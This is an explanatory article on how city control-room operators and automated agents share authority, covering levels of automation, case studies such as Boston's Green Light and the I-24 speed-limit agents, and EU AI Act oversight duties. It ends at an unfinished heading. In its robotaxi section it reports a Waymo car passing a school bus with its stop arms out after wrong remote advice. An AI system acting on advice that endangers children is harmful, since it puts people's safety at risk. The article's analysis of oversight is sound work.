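# Human-AI collaborative decision making in multi-agent smart-city systems: how operators and automated agents share control

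## City control rooms, automated agents and the people who run them

A city runs its traffic signals, electricity supply, ambulances and buses from control rooms, where staff watch live data and act on it, usually around the clock. Software now does part of this work, such as retiming signals as queues build, sending out ambulances and, in some places, answering phone calls. Human-AI collaborative decision making here means how people and software make decisions together while the service is running. It covers who may start or stop an action, who checks it, and what happens when there is no time to check.

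An operator is a person who monitors and directs a city service or fleet during live operation. An agent is a software system that senses part of the city, chooses actions to pursue an objective, and either takes or recommends those actions. This definition covers both a fixed-rule signal controller from the 1980s and an assistant that runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not they share an objective. In cities they often do not, because organisations such as bus companies and ambulance services buy their software separately and for different purposes.

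### What operators do during a shift

Traffic operators spend much of their shift finding out what has happened. For *Transportation Operations Center Operator Retention and Workload Mitigation Strategies*, Goodall (2025) visited all five traffic centres of the Virginia Department of Transportation, watched the work for three to four hours at each, and interviewed operators and managers. The operators monitor camera feeds, road sensors, radio, email and the computer-aided dispatch feed, a running log of incidents. They learn of most incidents from that log, and of others from police by telephone or roadside patrols by radio. They use the cameras mainly to learn more about known incidents. They then operate traffic control devices, keep in touch with police and patrols, and enter the event in a system that passes it on to the public traffic information service. *Highway Network Operations*,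 a manual from the World Road Association (PIARC), gives a similar sequence for incidents: detect, verify, dispatch a response, and notify.

Shifts in Virginia last 8 to 12 hours. The evening peak is the busiest and least popular shift, so managers often give it to new operators, some of whom feel overwhelmed and quit. Nights are slow. Operators told Goodall that they could manage the volume of incoming information, but they complained far more about the software they use to record events. Its road map can lag several years behind construction, and staff in Hampton Roads, a region with movable bridges and tunnels, claimed to have more than 30 workarounds in use at any time. An automated agent that planned with the same map would make the same mistakes and would not have the staff's workarounds.

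Virginia's centres manage major highways. The US Federal Highway Administration's Office of Operations says that staff managing city streets also watch movements at intersections and adjust signal times. Goodall's account of how operators gather information, and of busy and quiet shifts, probably applies to city control rooms too, but it has little relevance to signal timing, where agents are most common. Han, Ning and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* that cities worldwide use signal systems such as SCOOT and SCATS, which read sensors in the road and change the timings in real time by preset logic. Some centres also use software to monitor their cameras. Georgia's transport department told Goodall that it detects incidents on video automatically.

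*Electricity never stops flowing* (Ferraro, 2025) describes part of a night shift with three specialists at Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's extra-high-voltage network. One watches the whole network and orders redispatch, a change in where power enters the grid, when a line risks overload. Another balances generation and consumption by choosing among suppliers' offers on a shared platform. The third handles switching, receiving requests to take a line out of service four weeks in advance and writing the switching order. Engineers on the pylons then rely on the control room to check that the line carries no voltage. The night passed without a major event, but one specialist said that Swissgrid now needs redispatch several times a day, compared with about once a year two decades ago, mainly because solar and wind output fluctuates.

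Using interviews and questionnaires, Svensson also found that volatility in the power system has moved control room operators' work from monitoring to action. The work still includes long quiet spells. *Job Analysis of Gas and Electric Power Dispatchers*, a survey of 27 dispatchers, describes undemanding phases alternating with demanding, time-critical ones.

Most of this evidence comes from transmission, the high-voltage network between regions. A city depends more directly on distribution, the local network that feeds homes and hospitals. *Inside NV Energy's Control Room* (2026), a profile of a Nevada utility by the trade union IBEW 1245, describes distribution operators managing outages, responding to emergencies and coordinating switching with field crews. Ferraro's observations of switching and field crews therefore apply to a city better than the redispatch figures do.

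Agents that recommend actions are still scarce in control rooms. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, brings together researchers and staff from European grid, rail and air traffic organisations. It reports that grid engineers have limited access to automated assistants and look for remedies by hand, checking each one in a simulation. The fastest response, disconnecting a line that has been overloaded for too long, is already automatic.

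Emergency dispatch is urgent work, and many centres split it between a call taker, who questions the caller and sets the priority, and a dispatcher, who chooses and alerts the crew while keeping enough vehicles free for the next call. In an older ethnography of an ambulance control centre in a large UK metropolitan region, Martin, Bowers and Wastell examined how staff maintain a division of labour around a computerised dispatch system when the workload is high and circumstances keep changing. Software added to such a control room will be used by a team that already has its own habits.

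*From manual routines to life-saving automation*, by Fredman and Byrsell, describes how SOS Alarm, which answers Sweden's 112 calls, has automated part of ambulance dispatch. A person still takes the call and sets the priority. If the case is Priority 1A, the most critical medical category, the system then usually dispatches the ambulance with no further human step. This takes under two seconds, where staff used to need 20 to 30. In 2024 a pilot in three regions extended the automatic alert to volunteers trained in resuscitation. Byrsell works for SOS Alarm and Fredman for the company Heartrunner, which shares its name with the volunteer responders, so the account comes from interested parties. They write that patient safety has not suffered, but give no figures for wrong dispatches or survival.

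### Hybrid AI and the DesCartes programme

Hybrid AI combines learned models with physical models, rules or explicit reasoning. A purely learned model of a water network would predict pressures from past sensor readings. A hybrid model would also include the equations of flow, so it could work with fewer readings and would be less likely to predict physically impossible pressures.

DesCartes, in Singapore, may be the largest attempt to build a city programme around this idea. The French research organisation CNRS runs it through a local subsidiary, CNRS@CREATE, with universities from both countries. CNRS News' *Leading CNRS project on hybrid AI launched in Singapore* (2021) gave its budget as €35 million over five years, starting in late 2021, with some 30 doctoral students, 50 postdoctoral researchers and more than 80 academics expected to take part. CNRS@CREATE's *DESCARTES* puts the budget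 at about 50 million Singapore dollars. The programme aims for real-time decision making in "critical urban systems". The plans included matching electricity supply to demand and managing traffic for delivery drones, and the industrial partners for the case studies include Thales for drone control and EDF for energy.

In DesCartes, either the AI leads the decisions while people supervise it, or people lead them while the AI assists, depending on the application. A supervisor has to notice when a decision already under way is wrong, whereas an assisted decision maker has to judge advice before anything happens. Older scales of automation divide the same range into more levels. A single service can also combine both roles. In the Swedish dispatch chain, a person decides the priority and the software then acts on it.

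*WP4*, the CNRS@CREATE programme's plan for research on human-AI collaboration, argues for keeping people involved because people and AI can each supply what the other lacks. It holds that computational models cannot fully capture how people decide, and that people's perception and cognitive capacity are limited. The planned research also aims to develop methods for controlling sets of autonomous agents. Neither CNRS@CREATE nor CNRS News reports a trial in which city operators made better decisions with hybrid AI.

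### Why a city differs from one person with one AI tool

Someone who asks an AI tool for advice can usually consider the answer and ignore it, but an operator working with several agents has less freedom, partly because the agents have different objectives. A bus-priority agent will delay other traffic even when it works perfectly. Greater accuracy won't remove that conflict, because it comes from the objectives each agency set for its software.

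The agents' actions also interact. Mussi and colleagues give the example of dense rail networks, where a local decision to reschedule one train can affect the whole traffic flow, both immediately and later. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ambulance has four possible routes, the buses four diversions and the signals four plans, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The best ambulance route depends on which signal plan is running, so three recommendations that are each good separately can make a poor plan together.

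Coordination is harder when a city's systems have different owners. Even within a single transport department in Northern Virginia, Goodall found operators relaying messages between the customer service centre and local maintenance offices, and one call about trees in the road ended in a tense exchange. The US laboratory PNNL analysed interviews with grid operators after a blackout and concluded that neighbouring control rooms would have reason to phone each other even with complete data, because they need to know what the others are doing as well as what state the equipment is in. A city's agents would likewise need to share both their sensor data and their intended actions.

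Operators also have limited time to decide. Mussi and colleagues define the "Last Time To Decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a line will disconnect itself in ten minutes and a remedy takes seven to work (invented figures), the operator has three minutes to understand any recommendation and decide.

### How far automation has gone by late 2026

Rule-based signal control is in routine use, and prediction is the next step. Dubai's transport authority already manages traffic signals from one centre and is connecting the remaining signals. It plans to use AI to predict congestion and adjust signal timings in response, according to Khaleej Times' *AI-powered traffic lights in Dubai expected to cut congestion* (2026). In that article, an official said he expects congestion to fall by at least 10%, with other projects also contributing.

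Some emergency services now use AI agents to answer non-emergency calls. *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (Iowa Public Radio, 2026) describes short-staffed US centres that do this. Colorado Springs launched such an agent in September 2026, as Smith (2026) reports in *CSPD launches AI agent on non-emergency calls*. In Lake County, Indiana, an AI call taker has handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (CBS News, 2026). Judging its safety would require knowing how often it missed an emergency on the non-emergency line, which the call count doesn't measure.

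Milwaukee has been more cautious. In Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* (2026), the head of the city's emergency communications says the city is not automating emergency call handling. It uses software to simulate calls for trainees and to review recordings. He also promised an announcement later in the year about real-time tools.

Traffic departments have begun to use agents built on LLMs, so far mostly for analysis. Miovision (2026) sells one that answers engineers' questions about a city's signal network, diagnoses faults and cites the data behind its answers. Staff in Coquitlam, Canada, tested it before release. The company claims that it cuts the time needed to investigate a complaint or alert by up to 95%. Its announcement lists no function that changes a signal. *Optibus Launches AI Agent Designed Specifically for Public Transit Operations* (Haynes,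 2026) describes a transit software company's agent that is somewhat closer to live operation. It helps staff with scheduling, driver assignments and real-time decisions. Both products give people information or advice. Robotaxis have much more control, since they drive themselves and remote staff help when a car gets stuck.

LLMs that choose the signal phases themselves are still at the research stage. Han and colleagues list several, including LLMLight and CoLLMLight, which their developers tested in traffic simulators. The same survey covers older work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to reduce delays and queues. Han and colleagues report that this approach has weaknesses, including poor robustness to unexpected events, which is a serious drawback in a control room. They consider LLM agents more adaptable but describe the field as early-stage. Gains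 in simulation are hard to reproduce on real streets, where a water main may burst, police may set up a cordon or an operator may disagree with the agent.

A city-wide system of cooperating agents is still a proposal. *Towards Spatio-Temporal Intelligence Systems in Urban Space* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes present city operations as manual workflows and isolated systems for each domain, and sets out a research agenda for connecting agents to a "twin", a digital model of the city that updates as conditions change. For the electricity grid, the French and Dutch transmission companies RTE and TenneT helped define a use case for an assistant that recommends remedies for overloads.

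When 20 US transport agencies and partner organisations met in May 2026, they had moved on from whether to use AI to how to fund, contract for, govern and staff it, according to the National Operations Center of Excellence's *AI for TSMO Peer Exchange Report*. Evidence of what AI can contribute to city-scale decisions has not kept pace. In ai@cam's *Decision-making with AI* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Ramit Debnath, whose project works with English city councils, names this lack of information as one of the project's biggest challenges.

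### An invented example: the burst water main

The following case, including its names and numbers, is invented. At 17:02 on a weekday, a water main bursts under Mill Road, an arterial road running east to the hospital. Police close the road, and its traffic moves to Canal Street, which runs parallel and has four signalised junctions. One traffic operator is on duty. At 17:11, three agents request different signal plans for Canal Street.

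The ambulance service's routing agent requests a continuous eastbound green through all four junctions on Canal Street for an ambulance carrying a patient, which will reach the first junction at 17:16. The bus company's bus-priority agent requests a long green for the side street at the second junction, where six diverted buses must cross Canal Street from north to south. The city's signal-control agent, which minimises the average delay of general traffic, requests short eastbound greens at the first junction to keep the queue from blocking the junctions beyond. The signals can run only one of these plans at a time.

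| Plan requested by | Ambulance: time through the four junctions | Buses: average delay | Other vehicles: average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance-routing agent | 2 min | 9 min | 7 min |
| Bus-priority agent | 6 min | 3 min | 6 min |
| Signal-control agent | 5 min | 6 min | 4 min |

Each agent has found the best plan for its own objective, and none has malfunctioned. Changing the plan takes two minutes, because pedestrians must finish crossing and the current signal cycle must end. The operator therefore has until 17:14, three minutes after the requests arrive, to decide about the ambulance. At 17:12, an engineer from the water company phones the operator to say that water is spreading towards the third junction and that her crew may have to close a lane there. None of the agents has this information.

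## Who has the authority to decide

Authority means both the right and the practical ability to start, change, veto or stop an action. The right is much easier to grant than the ability. In the Mill Road example, the operator has the formal right at 17:11 to run any of the three signal plans on Canal Street or to reject them all. After 17:14 the operator still has that right, but no new plan can start before the ambulance arrives.

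To be able to decide in practice, the operator needs enough time before the action takes effect, information that would expose a bad plan, and a control that can change the plan. On Canal Street the operator has a control and three minutes, but learns about the third junction only because an engineer phones at 17:12. If the engineer had phoned at 17:15, the news would have come too late to help the ambulance.

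Having the right to control a system is different from being able to control it. A contract may give a city the final decision over its traffic signals even though the software has no button for stopping a plan. A technician may also be able to switch off a controller without having permission to do so.

### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known description of how people and computers divide authority is a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). The table paraphrases the 2000 version, and its right-hand column gives an invented example of each level on Canal Street.

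| Level | What the computer does | On Canal Street |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator works out a signal plan by hand |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | A screen lists every plan the junctions can run |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | The screen shows three plans |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends the ambulance plan |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The plan starts when the operator presses "approve" |
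| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The plan starts at 17:14 unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The plan starts at once and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The change appears only in a log that the operator can open |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | A message appears only if the software rates the change as important |
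| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The signals change with no message and no override |

Moving from level 4 to level 5 changes who carries out the plan. The step from level 5 to level 6 is much bigger in a busy control room because it changes what happens if the operator does nothing. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator finds out afterwards.

A single number also does not show which part of the work the computer does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a decision into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. They proposed judging a design first by its effects on the person, including workload, loss of skill and situation awareness (understanding what is happening and what comes next). The design would then be judged by its reliability and the consequences of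 its errors.

On Canal Street, the agents collect most of the information automatically from sensors and vehicle positions. The important exception is the possible lane closure, which the operator hears about by phone. Each agent's analysis is also automatic and predicts delays under its own plan, but no software works out how the closure would change those predictions. The operator chooses a plan, and the signal system carries it out automatically.

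The choosing stage is hard to place on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which describes one computer and one person. Each agent proposes a single plan, which is level 4, but the operator has to choose among three competing plans, which looks more like level 3. When organisations buy their agents separately, the operator can end up working at a level of automation that nobody planned.

### Consent, exception and the loop

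At level 5 of the scale, called management by consent, the agent acts only after the operator approves. Under management by exception, the agent acts unless the operator intervenes. This is level 6 if the operator has a set time to object before the agent acts. In some systems, the operator has no such time and can only stop an action already under way.

Suppose the phone call from the water company keeps the operator busy until 17:15. Under management by consent, no new plan starts, and the ambulance meets the signal plan already running. Under management by exception, a plan starts at 17:14 although nobody has considered the lane closure. Either outcome could be worse, so the city has to decide beforehand which one to risk. With three agents, it must also decide whose plan starts by default.

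Engineers and lawmakers often describe the same choices by where the human is relative to a "loop" of sensing and acting. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four positions for critical infrastructure, three of which are in, on and out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed without approval, which is management by consent. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a supervisor watches and can interrupt it, as in management by exception. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in routine decisions, although designers still build in safety limits and fallbacks.

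The remaining position, the human in command, has no place on the ten-level scale. This person decides on rules rather than individual actions, by setting goals, safety limits and when a problem must go to a human. For example, a council might rule that ambulances take priority over buses.

Sharma and Pursiainen match these positions to tasks. They would leave balancing electrical loads within milliseconds to automation, have a supervisor oversee routine operation and predictive maintenance, require approval for restoring service, and keep a human in command during crises. They give reasons for this proposal but have not tested it in a trial. They also acknowledge that stress and overload impair human judgement during crises, when the proposal relies on it most.

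AI4REALNET, a European research project on electricity, rail and air traffic control, uses three modes, which Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, define by who does what at each stage:

- In AI-assisted full human control, the AI gathers and combines information and may suggest decisions. The operator carries out every action.
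- In joint human-AI decision-making, both can observe, decide and act independently. Each therefore needs to know what the other is doing, when and how.
- In full AI-based control, the AI provides simple automatic functions, and the operator combines them to accomplish a task. If something fails, the system must fall back to a lower level of automation where the operator can intervene in detail.

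The project's report to the European Commission, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, calls the joint mode "co-learning" and adds "trustworthy" to the term "full AI-based control." A person keeps some authority even under full AI-based control. On Canal Street, the operator might order a clear route for the ambulance and leave the settings of all four junctions to the software. In the joint mode, the signal agent might run two junctions while the operator handles the other two, which would be dangerous if either lost track of who controlled which junctions.

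In practice, human operators have so far kept most of the control. GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe as one of the first AI decision-support tools in a transmission grid control room, works only in full human control mode. It offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want it to prove reliable, robust and explainable before anyone tries a more automated mode.

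### Signal timings that engineers approve

In Google's Project Green Light, a person makes the decision and has plenty of time to do so. The software infers an intersection's signal sequence from phone movements and looks for small improvements, such as moving five seconds of green from one direction to another. Google Research's *Green Light* explains that city engineers see each recommendation on a dashboard and can accept or reject it. If they accept, they make the change with the city's own tools, in as little as five minutes.

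By May 2025 Google's Green Light project was running in 18 cities and covered 114 intersections in Boston, according to the company's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). Vancouver began a pilot on 17 July 2026 that will last until the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*.

In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former Chief of Streets, gives the fullest account of how the approval works. Green Light does nearly all the gathering and analysis of traffic data, but it isn't connected to Boston's signal controllers. It can only suggest changes, which an engineer must then implement, so it is at level 4. Leaving out the connection also let the city start within weeks instead of the months or years a fully integrated system would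 have taken.

Franklin-Hodge gives two reasons for engineers to review the software's recommendations. First, the software sometimes infers the signal sequence wrongly, especially at complex intersections, and an engineer who knows the intersection can spot the error. Second, engineers consider factors that the software leaves out. For example, a longer signal cycle beside a train station might help drivers but would make pedestrians, the street's main users, wait. Boston's standards also guarantee pedestrians at least 20 seconds to cross a 45-foot road, regardless of traffic. The City of Boston describes a similar review in which engineers assessed each recommendation for safety, feasibility and effectiveness.

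Boston has applied Green Light's recommendations at more than a quarter of its 900 signalised intersections. Average delay at the changed intersections fell by 13%, but the city reversed the changes at about a third of the locations because they brought no improvement or made things worse. Engineers had approved all of those changes. Their review may well have removed worse ones, though Franklin-Hodge does not say how many recommendations they rejected. The remaining failures were found by measuring the results, since Green Light reports the effect of each change within a few weeks and recommends keeping or undoing it.

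Engineers can correct a mistake after seeing its results, which gives the city more authority than the approval step alone would. This works partly because a poor timing plan usually delays drivers by seconds and is easy to undo, whereas an operator who sends an ambulance down the wrong street cannot wait two weeks for an impact report. Franklin-Hodge ran the department that adopted the project, so his account is informed, but he also has an interest in the project's success.

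### Speed limits that change every 30 seconds

On Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, software sets the speed limits within bounds that people have set. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of the highway, each with its own agent. The agents learned by trial and error in a traffic simulator and have controlled the real signs since 8 March 2024.

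Every 30 seconds, each agent chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. It bases this on the speed and density of nearby traffic and the limit chosen at the next sign downstream, so that drivers approaching a queue see the limit fall in steps. With 67 signs, this comes to 134 decisions a minute, too many for any operator to approve one at a time.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) describes the wider system as recommending actions to the traffic control centre. For speed limits, however, the centre's software automatically checks the proposed limits against its constraints and posts them, which is level 7 or above.

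People exercise authority here mainly through four guard rules, which they wrote in advance:

- **Step-down rule.** Where signs warn of slowing traffic, the limit may drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. The software removes any choice that would break this rule before the agent chooses.
- **Speed matching.** The posted limit must stay close to the actual speed of traffic. If traffic is dense and moving at 43 mph (an invented reading) while the agent chooses 70, the guard posts 50.
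- **Maximum limit.** No sign may exceed the legal maximum for its stretch of road, which is 55 or 65 mph in some places.
- **No bounce.** A single sign may not show a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it. The guard changes a sequence of 30, 60, 50 to 30, 50, 50.

The control centre asked for speed matching so that it could easily explain the speed limits to motorists. Zhang and colleagues note that this rules out some more unusual ways of smoothing out waves of traffic, so the centre gave up a possible gain in traffic flow. Neither an agent nor an operator on shift can change that decision.

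How often the rules change an agent's decision depends on what one counts. Zhang and colleagues analysed 34 million decisions from the first six months. Across all the signs, the rules left the agents' choices unchanged in 81% of westbound decisions and 87% of eastbound ones. The abstract's figure of "up to 98%" excludes signs with a lower maximum, where the guard must step in whenever traffic is light. Even without those signs, the share fell to 86.5% in the eastbound peak hour, when the decisions matter more. All these figures count a choice as the agent's own even if the step-down rule had already removed some of its options. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found almost the same shares in the first weeks, so the balance between agents and guards was steady.

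The operator on duty has a much smaller role. The only override that Zhang and colleagues describe is a custom maximum limit, which operators can set for events such as roadworks. The software then posts the lower of the agent's choice and the operator's maximum. With this override, an operator could lower a limit that seemed too high but could not raise a limit of 30 that seemed needlessly low.

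Operators may also lack the information to object. When a crash or other incident caused unusual congestion, the agents lowered the speed limits within a minute on average, while the control centre recorded the event more than nine minutes after it began, enough time for each sign to make 18 decisions. Some staff now treat an unexpected drop in the limits as an alarm and turn the nearest cameras to see what has happened. This helps them notice incidents, but too late to veto the agents' response.

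The safety results are encouraging but support learned agents less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 26% reduction in the crash rate. In the detailed results, crashes fell 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, when periods with reduced speed limits were compared with periods in the year before launch when the system would have reduced them. At other times crashes rose 12%, and the abstract's 26% may be the sum of the two percentages. The data from the year after launch also cover both the learned agents and an older rule-based algorithm, which ran for most of that year. The U.S. Department of Transportation also cites the 14% fall, but this figure comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes on the road could account for part of it.

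In a better test of the agents themselves, both algorithms ran on the same traffic for 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, but only the learned agents controlled the signs. The learned agents correctly warned of very slow traffic ahead in 88.6% of cases, compared with 74.4% for the older rules, with almost no difference in false warnings. These results come from a highway with no pedestrians or cross traffic, so they may not hold for city signals. Guard rules around learned agents could carry over more easily, for example to protect pedestrian crossing times.

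### When the person advises and the car decides

Robotaxis reverse the usual roles, with people advising and the software deciding. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff neither drive its cars nor watch them continuously. When a car needs help, it sends a question to a remote worker, and the driving software may use or reject the answer. Staff also help after collisions. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote worker called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

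The ten-level scale has no level for Waymo's arrangement, in which a remote worker makes suggestions that the car need not follow. At the scale's lower levels, the computer suggests and the person decides. Waymo's formal arrangement could be described well enough as level 4 with the roles reversed, but an incident in Austin, Texas, shows that practice can depart far from it.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, which in Texas means drivers in both directions must stop on an undivided road like this one. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Several human drivers went past the bus. The car sent remote staff the question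 "is this a school bus with active signals?" and a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, but nobody was hurt.

The four stages describe this better than the ten levels do. The car gathered the information, controlled its own movement and had the formal authority to choose, but it handed over the part of the analysis that involved identifying what was in front of it. The car had no reason to remain stopped if the bus had no active signals, so establishing whether the signals were active nearly settled the decision.

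Waymo's software could in principle reject the answer, but it had presumably sent the question because its confidence was low, so it may have had little basis for overruling the reply. An operator who holds a veto but lacks the information to use it has the same difficulty. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, so its record cannot show how the software weighed the answer against its camera data.

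Other companies also rely on this safeguard. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on answers from seven autonomous-vehicle companies, all of which said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The senator's office, a critic of the industry, cites the Austin case as evidence against this claim. The NTSB's account supports the office on this point, since one car followed wrong and unsafe advice. How often this happens is unknown, partly because all seven companies refused to disclose how frequently their remote staff step in.

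The senator's office also asked whether a slow connection or a worker without a US driving licence might explain the error. The worker's US location makes both less likely. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, and it allows only overseas staff to work with just a foreign licence. A confusing image, a leading question or inattention would fit the record at least as well.

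Other companies divide authority differently. Tesla's remote staff have an advisory role, but the company told the senator's office that they can also take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Calling both jobs "remote assistance" obscures a difference that matters a good deal when something goes wrong.

One possible remedy is for a car to act at once on advice to stop or wait, but to get a second answer before following advice that releases it from a stop. On East Oltorf Street, this would have delayed the car by a few seconds. It would also add work for remote staff, and Waymo had about 70 of them on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. Software changes have not obviously solved the problem. Waymo had notified regulators of a recall to update 3,067 vehicles a month before the January incident. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that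 the NTSB later looked into another bus passing, which happened on 25 March.

### Whether levels of automation mislead designers

Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, David Woods and Matthew Johnson attacked the whole idea of levels in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues developed the alternative in *Coactive Design* (2014). Their case runs roughly as follows:

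1. A level of automation describes how a person and a machine divide up the work.
2. In joint work the parts depend on one another. Each side needs information, timing or results from the other.
3. Giving a task to the machine therefore changes the person's remaining work, and often adds new work, such as checking what the machine has done.
4. Two systems at the same level can differ greatly in how well each side can see, predict and direct what the other does.
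5. So a level gives a designer little idea of whether the system will work, and a designer who starts by picking a level may overlook what matters most.

Johnson and colleagues would have designers start with the dependencies between operators and automated agents, asking for each task who could do it, who could help, and what each side must be able to observe, predict and direct for that help to succeed.

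The Austin case fits this argument closely. Waymo's formal division of work was clear, with the car driving and the human advising. The failure occurred in their exchange, when the human gave a one-word answer to the car's question about the scene. On I-24, automating the speed limits also gave staff a new task, because they now look for a crash when they see an unexpected limit.

The strongest objection to this argument concerns only its last step. If an operator hasn't answered by 17:14, the software must still do something, and someone has to specify what, so that a buyer can write it into a contract and an accident investigator can find out what it was. Levels of automation work well for this narrow purpose. Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, defended them as a basic design decision in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018). Leyli-abadi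 and colleagues also keep levels and stages, but insist that no single division of work suits every field or situation.

The objection is a good reason not to use a level to predict how well people and machines will work together, but a city still has to say who may act without whom. It could assign a level to each action and each stage, then check the dependencies that the level leaves out. If the city set "level 5 for signal changes" on Canal Street, it would still have to work out how a phone call about a flooded lane reaches the agents.

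### Legal duties of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

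These duties cover the information and means people need to override a system, as well as the formal right to do so. They set no minimum time for a decision and do not require human approval of every action. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not forbid fully automated operation. An arrangement like the one on I-24 could in principle comply if people could monitor it properly and stop it.

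For critical infrastructure, the Act's high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act separately lists systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching ambulances, police and fire crews. A tool that retimes traffic signals only to reduce delay may fall outside the high-risk category. That depends largely on whether its failure could endanger people, and the Act's examples of safety components, such as systems that monitor water pressure, are fairly narrow.

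None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to critical infrastructure and emergency dispatch from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies, many of which allow governments to use algorithms in serious decisions if a person oversees them. He argues from earlier experiments and case studies that people mostly cannot do this job, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. The requirement still reassures officials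 and the public, so governments can adopt faulty systems that might otherwise have met more resistance. When one of these systems fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

Green proposes shifting the burden to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency adopted it.

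Green's claim about human ability has the most evidence behind it, but much of that evidence concerns decisions about individuals, such as risk scores in criminal courts. Boston's traffic engineers have more time than many of those decision makers and know their intersections well. Even so, changes at a third of the locations had to be reversed, and routine measurement after each change revealed the problem. That result supports Green's preference for institutional checks. His claim about reassurance is harder to establish, because it requires knowing that a city would have refused a system if it had no human overseer to point to, and cities rarely record this.

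The criticism applies only partly to Article 14, which accompanies other duties on risk management, accuracy and robustness and does not treat a human overseer as sufficient. But the article does not itself require a trial showing that overseers catch errors under working conditions. Managers could train control-room staff and install a stop button without knowing whether anyone would press it in time. If an operator has three minutes to act, a rehearsal with deliberately faulty recommendations would be better evidence than a written procedure.

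Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame a human who had little control over an automated system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) explains the idea using cases that include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Elish compares the nearest operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

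The worker in Michigan is an obvious candidate for this role, because the answer "No" was wrong and the record shows exactly who gave it. But Waymo designed the question, selected and trained the staff, and decided how readily its cars would act on a reply. The concept does not excuse every operator. The worker would fairly bear a share of the blame if they had a clear picture of the stop arms and plenty of time. The NTSB's final report would help settle this if it established what the worker could see, how long they had to look, and what would have happened if they had not answered.

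## How operators and agents settle on a plan together

The methods described so far would not let the operator on Canal Street ask for a fourth signal plan, one that gives the ambulance most of what it needs and delays the buses less. Finding such a plan usually takes negotiation, which here means that an operator and one or more agents repeatedly exchange options, constraints and priorities until they adopt a plan. An option is a complete plan that could run. A constraint rules out some plans, for example by capping the ambulance's delay. A priority ranks two aims when no available plan can fully meet both.

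### Approval, bargaining and negotiation

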